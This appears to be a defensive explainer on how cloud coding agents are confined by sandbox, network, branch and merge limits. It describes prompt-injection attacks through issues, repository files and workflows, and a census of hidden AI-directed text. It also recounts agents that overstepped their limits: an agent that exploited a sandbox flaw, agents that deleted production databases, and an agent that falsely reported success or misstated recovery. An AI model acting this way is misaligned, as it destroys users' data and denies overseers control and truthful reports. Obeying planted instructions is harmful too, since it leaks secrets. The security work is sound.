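# Branch and pull-request confinement in cloud-hosted coding agents

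## What a cloud coding agent does and where its limits lie

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs code on a remote machine supplied by its vendor, without a person approving each step. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or adding tests, and the agent works on a copy of the project while the developer does something else. It then proposes changes for a person to accept or reject. Codex from OpenAI, Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, Jules from Google and Claude Code on the web from Anthropic all follow roughly this pattern. The design is meant to give the agent a lot of freedom on a machine that matters little, while a person decides which changes reach the code that users depend on. How well this works depends on settings controlled by the agent's vendor, the customer and the code host (the company that stores the shared copy of the project).

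Three of these products reached the public within five days in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a research preview of Codex on 16 May. GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of its agent, then called Copilot coding agent, on 19 May. Google had shown an early version of Jules in December 2024, and Korevec's *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (2025) announced the public beta on 20 May. The designs have since changed. Codex started with no internet access during a task, but OpenAI let users turn it on less than three weeks later. Copilot at first delivered all its work through pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project). GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published on 31 March, announced the agent's present name and the end of that requirement.

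*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) counted 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025. The count is more than a year old and matches cloud-hosted agents only loosely, because it leaves out Jules and includes Cursor and Claude Code, which developers also run on their own computers. Only 33,596 of the pull requests, under 4%, came from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmark count, a rough sign of popularity). Most of the recorded activity was therefore in little-known projects and is weak evidence of practice in large ones.

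### Repositories, branches and workflows

These agents work with Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. The example used here to explain Git's vocabulary is an invented small company that runs an online booking service.

The company's repository holds the service's files and a record of every change made to them. It is private, so only people the company admits can read it, and GitHub is its code host. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author and a short message. Commits accumulate on a branch, a separate line of changes, so a developer can leave half-finished work on one branch without disturbing anyone working on another. The default branch, often named "main", is the one the project treats as its real code. Developers push their commits, which means sending them from their own machines to the shared copy on the code host.

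A pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. The code host shows the changes as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, where colleagues can comment on them. GitHub describes the usual routine as creating a branch, committing changes to it, opening a pull request and merging once everyone agrees. People worked this way long before agents did, and agent vendors adopted the routine largely unchanged.

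A continuous integration (CI) workflow is an automated job that builds, tests or deploys code when something happens in the repository. Two common uses, according to GitHub, are testing every pull request and deploying merged pull requests to production, the live system. The booking service has one workflow that tests every pull request and another that deploys every merge to the default branch. The deployment needs no further approval, so merging a change also releases it to customers.

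The company also has two secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to other systems). The test workflow needs a package-registry token, which lets a machine download the company's private software packages needed to build the service. The deployment workflow needs a cloud deployment key, which lets its holder replace the running service.

### One task, from request to merged change

Suppose customers complain that a cancelled booking still blocks its time slot. A developer at the company hands the bug to Codex.

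According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container, an isolated workspace on a remote machine, and copies the repository into it at the branch the developer selected. In the set-up phase, a script then installs what the project needs. This script has internet access and can use secrets, including the package-registry token. Codex removes the secrets before the agent phase, when the model chooses and runs commands, and applies the customer's network setting for that phase.

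The model now works in a loop. It reads the cancellation code, edits it, runs the tests and edits again. If the repository has an AGENTS.md file, where developers leave instructions for agents, the model looks there for the project's test commands. At launch, OpenAI said tasks usually took between one and 30 minutes. When the loop ends, the developer sees a written answer and a diff. The shared repository has not changed yet. The developer can ask for corrections, discard the changes or open a pull request.

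If the developer opens a pull request, the test workflow runs the agent's code again, on machines where the agent's network setting doesn't apply. A colleague reads the diff, approves it and merges it. The deployment workflow then uses the cloud key to release the new version to customers.

A developer can assign Copilot an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests. Copilot then starts work in a temporary machine on GitHub Actions, the service that also runs GitHub's CI workflows. As it works, it pushes commits to its own branch in the company's real repository, before anyone has looked at the code. GitHub limits each task to one repository, one branch, at most one pull request and 59 minutes, according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. By default, the test workflow runs only after someone with write access (permission to change the repository) approves it. Jules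 copies the repository into a virtual machine on Google Cloud and, according to Korevec, presents a plan, its reasoning and a diff.

### The four limits and who enforces them

The cancellation fix is subject to four limits on its way from request to live service. The first is the sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent runs commands. The last is the merge gate, the set of rules a pull request must satisfy before it can enter the default branch.

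| Limit | What it restricts | Who enforces it | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files and programs that the agent's commands can reach | The agent's vendor | Which repository, tools and secrets to put inside |
| Network | The internet addresses those commands can contact | The agent's vendor | How much to open or close, where the product offers a choice |
| Branch | The place in the repository where the agent's changes can land | The vendor and the code host | Branch rules: who may push, delete or merge, and after which checks |
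| Merge gate | What enters the default branch | The code host | The rules themselves, and who reviews |

Vendors' terms can mislead. Korevec writes that Jules "doesn't need a sandbox", but the same post says it runs in a secure virtual machine, which is a sandbox in the sense used here. The agents also differ in their default network access. Codex cuts off the internet during the agent phase, Copilot filters it through a firewall, and Jules allows it.

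Who enforces the limits also depends on the product. When Codex works on a GitHub repository, OpenAI runs the container and GitHub enforces the branch rules. With Copilot, GitHub is both the vendor and the code host, which makes the limits simpler to coordinate but means the customer relies on one company's engineering for all four.

A limit has to hold whether or not the model cooperates, so it matters whether a vendor's restriction is an instruction to the model or is enforced outside it. The system message that OpenAI published with the first Codex model included an instruction not to create new branches, which a model could misread or ignore. Copilot's branch limit is enforced through the agent's credentials. GitHub states that the agent cannot run Git's push command directly and can push to only one branch, so a model that tried to write to the default branch would be unable to.

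The customer has most of the responsibility for controlling what gets merged. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and GitHub also stops the person who requested the work from approving it. But the second restriction has little effect unless the customer has set a rule requiring approval before a merge. If the booking service has no such rule, the developer who asked for the cancellation fix can merge it alone, perhaps after a glance at the diff, and the deployment workflow will publish it.

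### Three sources of harm

A cloud coding agent can go wrong in three ways that call for different defences. It can make an honest mistake, follow an instruction that an outsider planted in something it read, or exceed its instructions without outside influence.

The usual failure is a mistake, such as an edit that frees the time slot but breaks refunds. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the Codex launch, points out that isolation changes the harm a mistake can do. An agent with network access could delete data in a remote database or send so many requests that it knocks a server over. An agent on a developer's own computer could destroy local files. Inside a sandbox without a network, a coding error mostly ends up as bad lines in a diff, where tests and a reader may catch it.

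A coding agent can also falsely report success, which OpenAI lists as a separate risk. In early tests, Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. On artificial test cases, training raised the share in which the agent correctly admitted failure from 15% to 85%. Those figures come from the developer and describe a model from May 2025, so they don't indicate the error rate of current products. They still give a reason to check the agent's summary against its logs and diff, because the sandbox, network setting and branch limit don't affect whether the summary is true.

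Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's wishes. At the booking service, an employee might paste a customer's complaint containing such text into an issue. Private repositories are also vulnerable. OpenAI notes that even with internet access off, injections can arrive through the repository, its dependencies (the outside packages it builds on) and whatever OpenAI's customer put into the environment. An injection could, for example, lead the agent to add a backdoor to the code, destroy data or send code or secrets somewhere their owner did not approve, which is called exfiltration. In OpenAI's test, the launch model ignored 98% of injections. However, the attacks included fairly crude ones, such as telling the model to print a set word as its answer, and the figure does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting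 the text until it works.

In the last case, the agent oversteps without any attacker. OpenAI has described such an incident with one of its own models, which had been told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The instructions of NanoGPT, the project it was working on, said to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was meant to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and opened a pull request in a public repository. This is a single incident, described briefly by the company concerned, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it suggests that a sandbox's strength depends partly on the model inside it. Opening pull requests is what these products are built to do, but the model opened this one in the wrong place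 and without permission.

The same limit can therefore work well against one source of harm and poorly against another. A reviewer looking for mistakes has a fair chance of finding the broken refunds, since nobody has tried to hide them, but could miss an injected backdoor, whose author may have written it to look harmless. A stricter prompt is weak protection against an agent that oversteps, because such an agent is already disregarding its prompt.

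### GitHub's six principles

Six months after the launch, GitHub published its reasoning for this design in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure* (Zhade, 2025). The post describes three classes of risk: exfiltration, prompt injection, and doubt about who is responsible for an agent's action. These do not match the three sources above one-to-one, since a leak, for instance, can begin with either a mistake or an attack. The post then gives six rules for all of GitHub's hosted agents.

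Three of the rules concern what goes into the agent. GitHub shows the user which files supply the agent's context and tries to strip out invisible text. It takes context only from authorised users, so Copilot reads issue comments only from people with write access. It also withholds sensitive material that the agent does not need, such as CI workflow secrets. Another rule puts a firewall around the agent, though Zhade adds that traffic to MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools, such as database access) automatically bypasses it. A further rule requires every action to name both the person who started it and the agent. Commits therefore list Copilot as author and the person as co-author, and GitHub's *Application card* adds that each commit links to the log of the session that produced it.

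The remaining rule, which matters most for the merge gate, is that an agent may not "initiate any irreversible state changes without a human in the loop". Zhade explains that in practice Copilot could open pull requests but not commit to the default branch, and a person had to start the CI workflows on its code. This is a vendor's account of its own design, not a test of it. GitHub has since given customers the option to let workflows run without approval. It also now offers automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, so no person reads the request before work begins.

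Even in its strict form, the rule depends on what counts as irreversible. No later change to the branch can undo the leak of a secret from the sandbox, so preventing leaks depends on the network limit and on what the agent is given. In the booking service, a person approves the merge, as the rule requires, and the deployment workflow then publishes the change immediately. If the new cancellation code overwrites customers' bookings, the company can restore the old code with Git, but it will need a database backup to restore the bookings.

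## Choosing the repositories, credentials and machine

Before the first task, someone at the company has to decide which machine the agent runs on, which repositories it can read and which credentials are available there. A sandbox protects only what the customer keeps out of it. If the booking service's deployment key is inside, the agent's commands can use it, however well the vendor has isolated the machine. "Credential" here means the password, key or token itself, because vendors use "secret" for one particular kind of setting.

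### The machine

Vendors build sandboxes mainly from virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system, on hardware that it shares with other virtual machines. A container has its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same host. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape a container, while a program in a virtual machine would usually also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines. Vendors can also put containers inside virtual machines, so knowing that a sandbox uses containers isn't enough to tell how strong its isolation is.

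According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's containers have no access to the host or to unrelated data. Copilot's temporary machine is a GitHub Actions runner (a computer that carries out automated jobs) and runs Ubuntu Linux by default, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. Jules gets a fresh virtual machine for each task, according to Google's *FAQ*, and Claude Code on the web gets one for each session. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists that machine's approximate size as four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk.

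The main advantage of a cloud machine is that it starts without the developer's personal files. A developer's laptop may contain saved logins to the company's database, cloud account and email, and an agent running there may come across them while looking for something else. A Claude Code cloud session starts from a fresh copy of the repository, so it has whatever the team has committed but not the tools and settings that exist only on the developer's computer.

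Customers can give up some of this separation. GitHub lets them run Copilot on their own runners, for instance to reach systems inside the company network. It recommends using each runner for only one job, since a reused runner could still hold files from earlier work. Copilot's built-in firewall doesn't work on these machines, so customers have to switch it off and supply other network controls. Anthropic likewise makes customers responsible for isolation, network access and Git credentials when they host the sessions themselves.

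An agent used through a browser may not be running in the cloud. Anthropic's Remote Control feature connects the same web interface to Claude Code running on the developer's own computer. The booking service has no internal system that the agent needs to reach, so a vendor-hosted machine suits it better than either alternative.

### Which repositories to connect

Suppose the booking company has two more private repositories, one with its accounting software and one with its server configuration. The cancellation fix doesn't require either one.

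Copilot is limited to one repository per task, and its standard credential works only in that repository. But GitHub makes the agent available in all repositories unless someone disables it, except those owned by managed user accounts (accounts that an employer controls). The company would therefore need to disable it for the server configuration. For Jules, the customer chooses the repositories in the GitHub settings for Google's app. A Claude Code session can use GitHub's programming interface only for repositories that the user has attached to the session.

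An agent with read-only access to a repository cannot damage it but can still leak its contents. Each extra repository in a session adds data that could leak and text in which someone could hide a prompt injection, so a leak becomes both more likely and more harmful.

One session with access to five repositories has about five times the expected loss of five sessions with one repository each. Let *p* be the small chance that a repository contains an injection that works, and *v* the loss from leaking that repository. The five separate sessions have a combined expected loss of about 5*pv*. The single session has about a 5*p* chance of encountering a working injection, and a leak then exposes all five repositories, for a loss of 5*v*, so its expected loss is about 5*p* × 5*v* = 25*pv*.

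The calculation assumes that the agent reads text from every repository and can send data out. It also treats all repositories as equal, which they rarely are. The booking company's server configuration might be worth more to an attacker than everything else it owns. A public repository where strangers can write issues is a much more likely source of injections than a private one, so giving the agent access to both in one session is particularly risky.

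Some tasks need more than one repository, such as a change to a shared library and the programs that use it. The company can attach the extra repositories for that task and remove them afterwards. If it leaves every repository attached for convenience, even a routine bug fix exposes all of them.

### What happens to a credential

The booking service's registry token is a useful test case because the agent cannot build or test the project until something has downloaded the private packages.

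Codex lets users store the token as either an environment variable or a secret. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system makes available to programs. It remains available for the whole task, so any command the agent runs could read a token stored there. OpenAI stores a secret with an extra layer of encryption, decrypts it when a task runs, and removes it before the agent phase.

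This two-phase design works well for package installation, since most projects need their packages only once, before any editing starts. But if the cancellation fix turns out to need another private package, the agent will have no token to fetch it, and a developer will have to change the set-up and run the task again.

Codex removes the stored secret, but a set-up script can still make a copy of it. OpenAI explains that the script runs in a separate command session, so a variable exported there disappears when the agent phase begins. Developers can keep a value by writing it to a start-up file. This is sensible for ordinary settings, but it would leave the registry token available to the agent. Some package managers also save tokens in configuration files, so the booking service's script should delete any such file before it finishes.

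Copilot has no equivalent removal step. GitHub stores secrets separately for different services, and Copilot receives only those in the store named "Agents". CI workflow secrets, such as the deployment key, are in the "Actions" store, so Copilot doesn't receive them by default. However, most values in the Agents store become environment variables that the agent's commands can read while it works, according to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub masks secret values in the session logs, which hides them from people who read the logs but not from the agent.

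GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced the Agents store on 8 May. Until then, customers had to configure Copilot's secrets one repository at a time. An organisation's owners can now save work by sharing one secret with all repositories, all private ones or a selection. Sharing a registry token with only selected repositories is safer, because a token shared with all of them is available to every Copilot task in the organisation, including tasks that never use the registry.

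Customers don't need to store a token for packages hosted on GitHub. An administrator gives the repository access to the package, and the set-up steps use the token that GitHub Actions supplies for the job. GitHub considers this safer than a long-lived personal token with permissions across the organisation. A registry run by another company still needs a stored token.

Claude Code on the web protects its GitHub credential more thoroughly than any other credential. Anthropic keeps the real credential encrypted on its own servers and gives the session's machine a short-lived substitute, valid only for that session. When the agent uses Git, the request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the substitute, replaces it with the real credential and passes the request on to GitHub. A script that looks for a GitHub token in the standard environment variable usually finds only a placeholder.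 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that this design is meant to keep an attacker who takes control of code in the sandbox from stealing the real Git credential.

The booking service's registry token does not have this protection. Claude Code's cloud environments have no dedicated secrets store, and Anthropic tells customers not to put credentials in environment variables. Any command in the session, and anyone who uses the environment, can read those variables. On team and enterprise plans, administrators can share one environment with every member of the organisation, which would expose a token stored there to all of them. Setting a personal GitHub token as a variable also weakens the GitHub arrangement, because that token enters the machine unchanged.

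Google advises Jules customers to take the same precautions as on any public or shared computer, and not to commit credentials to a repository. The advice matters for every product, since they all work on a copy of the repository. If a token has been committed, the company should revoke it and issue a new one, because Git keeps the earlier version even after a later commit removes the token.

Hiding a credential from the agent prevents theft, but the agent may still be able to use what the credential unlocks. If the name of a Copilot secret starts with a certain prefix, GitHub passes the secret only to MCP servers. GitHub's example is a token for Sentry, an error-tracking service, which lets the agent look up error reports. That is low-risk if the tools can only read. But if the booking service connected an MCP server that could delete database records, the agent could delete bookings without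 seeing the password. Anthropic's proxy likewise stops the agent from taking the GitHub credential but still forwards the requests it permits. So the company has to check what each connected tool can do, as well as where its credential is stored.

### What remains between tasks

Starting each task on a completely fresh machine would be safest, but installing packages every time is slow, so vendors save the result of the set-up phase and reuse it.

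To build its cache, Codex copies the repository's default branch into a container, runs the set-up script and saves the container's state for up to 12 hours. A later task starts from that saved state, switches to its own branch and can run a shorter maintenance script to update packages. By this account, Codex saves the cache before the agent has done anything, so one task's agent should be unable to leave a harmful file in it for the next task.

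If the set-up script saves the registry token to disk or installs a package that an attacker has tampered with, every task that starts from the cache gets the token or package too. For Business and Enterprise customers, all users with access to the environment share the cache. A mistake in one developer's script can therefore expose the token to a colleague's agent, whose task might include a customer complaint containing a prompt injection.

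Codex rebuilds the cache when someone changes the set-up script, the maintenance script, a variable or a secret, and users can also reset it by hand. Resetting it makes sense after removing a bad package, but if a token has already leaked, the company also has to revoke it at the registry.

Anthropic keeps its snapshot for longer, roughly seven days. The snapshot preserves files and installed packages but not running programs. Packages that the agent installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions. Anthropic lists three triggers for a rebuild: a change to the set-up script, a change to the allowed network addresses, and expiry. It doesn't list a change to an environment variable, so if a company replaces a token stored in one, copies of the old token may remain on disk.

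A failed set-up can leave files behind as well. When one of Copilot's set-up steps fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and begins work. If the last step was supposed to delete a saved credential, the credential will still be on the machine. A Claude Code session, by contrast, doesn't start if its set-up script fails. By default, anyone with write access can edit Copilot's set-up file, although the agent uses only the version on the default branch. GitHub suggests branch rules that require particular people to review changes to that file, which is worth doing when the steps handle credentials.

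### Two deleted production databases

The best-known harm from an agent with live credentials happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service that builds and hosts programs from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes that Lemkin had declared. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

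Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". The agent's explanation was that it had panicked, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. Masad's acknowledgement that an agent doing development work could reach the production database is more informative.

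In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases. He also promised a planning-only mode for the agent, but this helps only while the user leaves it on. The separation is the stronger remedy because it works even when the model fails to follow an instruction, as it did with the freeze.

Replit's agent ran on Replit's platform, not on Lemkin's computer. Remote hosting did not protect the production database, because the agent had access to it. Branch rules and review would not have helped either, since the agent acted on the database directly, without a pull request that someone could reject.

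A separate machine can prevent incidents like one from 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, said that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

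The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the live system, and had run into a problem with credentials.

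Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, although Techzine reports that PocketOS intended it for a limited purpose. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design hadn't made the right choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

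Techzine wrote that some data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had restored all of it, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The deletion had made the backups appear unavailable, which may explain Techzine's report. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its API as well.

A vendor-hosted sandbox would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the token was on the user's machine. The sandbox would not have helped if the token had been in the repository or copied into the agent's environment. A token limited to staging should have stopped the deletion wherever the agent ran. The 48-hour delay would not have stopped the agent, but it would have made the damage easier to reverse.

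These two well-documented incidents are little evidence of how often agents destroy data, but in both the agent needed only a credential with enough permissions and a route to the service that accepted it. A cloud coding agent with both could do the same. The table shows when a key that can delete a database through a cloud provider's API would allow this.

| Product | How the key comes within reach | When the agent can contact the provider |
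|---|---|---|
| Codex | The customer sets it as an environment variable, or the set-up script leaves a copy | The customer has opened internet access to the provider's address |
| Copilot | The customer puts it in the Agents store as an ordinary secret | The firewall allows the address, or the customer has switched the firewall off |
| Claude Code on the web | The customer sets it as an environment variable | The network setting allows the address, and the default already covers many Amazon and Google cloud addresses |
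| Jules | Someone commits it to the repository | Internet access is already on |

### The booking service's token and key

The booking service should have a separate registry token for the agent, with permission to download only the packages the project needs. If the agent shared the test workflow's token, cancelling that token after a suspected leak would also stop the tests. A separate token also makes the agent's downloads easier to pick out if the registry keeps a log.

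In Codex, the company should store the new token as a secret, and the set-up script should delete any copy it makes. With Copilot, the company needs no stored token if its packages are on GitHub. If they are elsewhere, it should put the token in the Agents store for this repository only and accept that the agent can read it.

The choice is harder with Claude Code on the web. The company could put a narrow download token in an environment variable, where everyone who uses the environment can see it, or copy the private packages into the repository. Copying avoids the token but makes the repository larger, and someone has to keep the copies updated. The visible token may be acceptable for a company with three developers who can all read the packages anyway, but it probably isn't for a large organisation with a shared environment. Copying the packages would also work for Jules, without anyone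 committing a token.

Anyone who steals a download token can download the company's private software but cannot use the token to change the live service. The worst result is a leak, and the agent's network access largely determines whether an attacker can cause one.

The deployment key should not go into any agent's environment. The agent can fix the cancellation bug and run the tests without it, so including it would only add risk. The key stays in the Actions store, where the deployment workflow can use it but Copilot cannot. The agent does need a database for its tests, and one inside the sandbox that holds only invented bookings is enough. Anthropic's machines come with PostgreSQL installed, and the agent can start it when a test needs it.

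One lesson from PocketOS is that a key that can replace the running service may also be able to delete the storage behind it. If the cloud provider offers narrower keys, the company should give the deployment workflow one that cannot delete data. It should also keep a backup that the key cannot change or delete, which would help too if merged code overwrote live bookings.

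## Limiting whose text can instruct the agent

Keeping the deployment key out of the sandbox limits what an attacker could gain by misleading the agent. The company can also limit who gets a chance to mislead it. To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker must write text that reaches the model. A project's issues and comments are often the easiest way to do this, because anyone with a GitHub account can write them on a public repository.

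### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

A model working on the cancellation bug receives its vendor's instructions, the developer's request, the text of the issue and, as it works, the contents of files and the output of commands. All of this arrives as one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Vendors mark where the parts begin and train their models to give some parts more authority than others. But Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model still has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

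Issues make the problem harder because they consist largely of requests. A customer's issue might ask the company to free a time slot as soon as someone cancels, and then ask for the company's passwords. The agent should act on the first request and ignore the second, although both are in plain English from the same person. A rule to ignore every instruction in an issue would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from fixing the cancellation bug.

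A README carries less of this risk for the project itself, because the project's maintainers write it and visitors' agents read it. An attack there would mean maintainers attacking their own users. Issues and comments are riskier because outsiders write them and the project's own agents read them, often with a token that lets them change the repository.

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent to reveal private information about its user. The agent was connected to GitHub through an MCP server that gave it access to the user's repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison called the combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An attack of this kind needs all three, so a company can block it by controlling whose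 text the agent reads, even if the agent has private data and an open network.

### GitHub's filters for Copilot

GitHub lets only people with write access to a repository start Copilot on a task there. It also filters out hidden text and outsiders' comments. Hidden text includes HTML comments, which stay in an issue's raw text but don't appear on the page.

The write-access rules don't filter the text of the issue itself. On a public project, a stranger can file an issue and a maintainer can assign it to Copilot, which then reads the stranger's description. Zhade asks whether the agent is then following the filer's directive or the assigner's. GitHub answers that the agent works under the permissions of the person who started it, which makes the maintainer responsible for reading the issue before assigning it.

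Hidden text would defeat that check, because the agent would receive text that the maintainer hadn't seen when approving it. Removing the hidden text lets both read the same thing, but the removal may be incomplete. It also doesn't stop visible instructions, which a maintainer could easily miss in the middle of a 500-line error log.

The booking service's repository is private, so strangers can't open issues there. Their text arrives through employees instead, for example when one pastes a customer's complaint into an issue. The employee has write access, so GitHub's checks on the author let the complaint through. It would be safer for the employee to describe the bug in their own words and leave the original message in the customer-support system.

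Filters on issues and comments also do not cover the repository's files. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (1 July 2026) reported a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which an apparently clean repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk. A team that asks an agent to work on unfamiliar code should therefore treat that code as text from outsiders, no matter who assigned the task.

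### When an event starts the agent

An automation can start Copilot on an issue before a maintainer has read it. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced on 2 June that a new issue or a new or updated pull request can trigger an automation. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) announced on 3 August that a comment containing a chosen phrase can also trigger one. The booking service could use an automation to label each new issue as a bug or a request.

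By default, an automation ignores events from people without write access, though its creator can choose to accept those events. GitHub launched the feature for private and internal repositories only and promised support for public ones later. The default matters most on a public project, where accepting them would let any GitHub user start the agent.

This default depends on who caused the event, and that person may not have written the text. If an employee pastes someone else's complaint into a new issue, the automation runs. GitHub also warns that an issue or pull request created by one automation could trigger another. The first agent might then repeat an outsider's instruction in its summary, and the second agent would receive it from a more trusted author.

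Several other defaults limit the damage. An automation can act only in its own repository and with the tools its creator selects. Copilot's usual rules on approving pull requests and running CI workflows also apply, with the creator treated as the person who requested the work. The choice of tools deserves the most care. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes a button that has Copilot suggest tools based on the prompt, but a person should check, for example, whether a labelling task needs permission to push code.

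Colleagues may have trouble checking these choices. Anyone with write access can create an automation, but only its creator can see its settings, so even the repository's administrators can't inspect them. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so they don't go through pull requests. Colleagues can see the sessions an automation starts, including the prompt and logs, but only after it has run. An administrator who finds this unacceptable can disable automations for the repository.

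GitHub also offers Agentic Workflows, a separate feature for running agents as CI jobs. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in this feature and named it GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker could extract data from private repositories by posting a single issue in a public one. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes Noma's proof of concept, in which the issue was written as a request from a sales executive and included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file. Removing hidden text would not have helped if the question was visible, but an agent without access to the private repository could not have leaked its data.

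Agentic Workflows can also filter what an agent reads by how much the project trusts the author. By default, the minimum trust level is "approved" in public repositories, and private repositories have no minimum. The filter doesn't suit a workflow that sorts bug reports from strangers, because it would remove those reports. For such workflows, GitHub suggests letting everything through and using other safeguards. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance includes one such safeguard, which blocks any change that isn't on a list of permitted changes.

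Restricting who can start an agent is often simpler than judging what it reads. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on AI systems in live CI workflows. A malicious pull-request description extracted a token from a Codex-based reviewer, while similar requests in issues failed against a Claude reviewer and a Gemini assistant. Where outsiders could start a workflow through an issue, the paper recommends accepting the trigger only from the project's owners and members. Outsiders could still report bugs without being able to start the agent.

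### A census of hidden instructions

These demonstrations show that attacks can work but not how often anyone tries them. Nakibly and Babo's census of November 2026 is the first large measurement of this on GitHub. Both work for Radware, a security company that could benefit from concern about such attacks, but their main finding, that attacks are rare, doesn't obviously serve that interest. They have published their tool and their reasoning for each label so that others can check them.

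They collected every public issue and pull request that users created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They added about 47.6 million more from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to cover comments, reviews and earlier months. They searched all of these for HTML comments. When they tried a simpler keyword search on a month of data, 116 of its 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them people discussing prompt injection.

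| What remained after each step | Items |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, leaving out known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast model suspected of containing an injection | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items with hidden text from outside the project's templates | 5,251 |
| Items that people confirmed as hidden text aimed at AI | 2,281 |

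GitHub copies a project's standard form, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. Without the template check, the study would have attributed text written by project maintainers to thousands of ordinary users. In the manual review, reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks. They found another 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category. A second reviewer then labelled a sample of 243 items, including every attack, without seeing the first labels.

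In 1,519 of the 2,281 findings, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example through a hidden note that one agent had claimed an issue. Another 374 steered what an AI system wrote, for example by requesting reviews in Japanese, and 345 restricted or exposed outside agents, for example with a warning not to edit a section reserved for people. The remaining 43, about 2%, were attacks, meaning attempts to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. A separate search of README files in two million popular repositories found attacks in four, two of them copies.

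Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance by telling it that an issue had already passed a check. The attackers aimed 24 attacks at a particular agent run by the project: 17 at agents that sort new issues, five at agents in CI workflows and two at code reviewers. The other 19 addressed any coding agent that read the text. In nine cases the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that they had studied the project's workflow first.

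The owner of a small game on Discord, a chat service, used a bot to turn players' feature requests into issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One request contained a hidden instruction to award the player a million points and keep this secret during review. A booking company that automatically turned customers' support forms into issues would be open to the same attack, because the form's account would file the issue on the customer's behalf.

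The overall rate of findings more than doubled, from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents, whose rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. Attacks did not surge over the same months, with counts of 15, 5, 8 and 4. A single account posted 11 of June's 15 attacks, in its own repositories. Without that account, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4, which are too few to show a trend.

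The growth could still help attackers later. Anyone who can comment can imitate a project's hidden notes, and 47 of the notes, in ten projects, recorded things like an approval or a bypassed check. An agent that trusts such a note without verifying its author could accept a forged one. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the projects verify authorship, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes.

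Attacks also stay online for a long time. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Agents can still read a closed issue, so a maintainer who finds an injection should delete the text.

### What the replay and the census leave open

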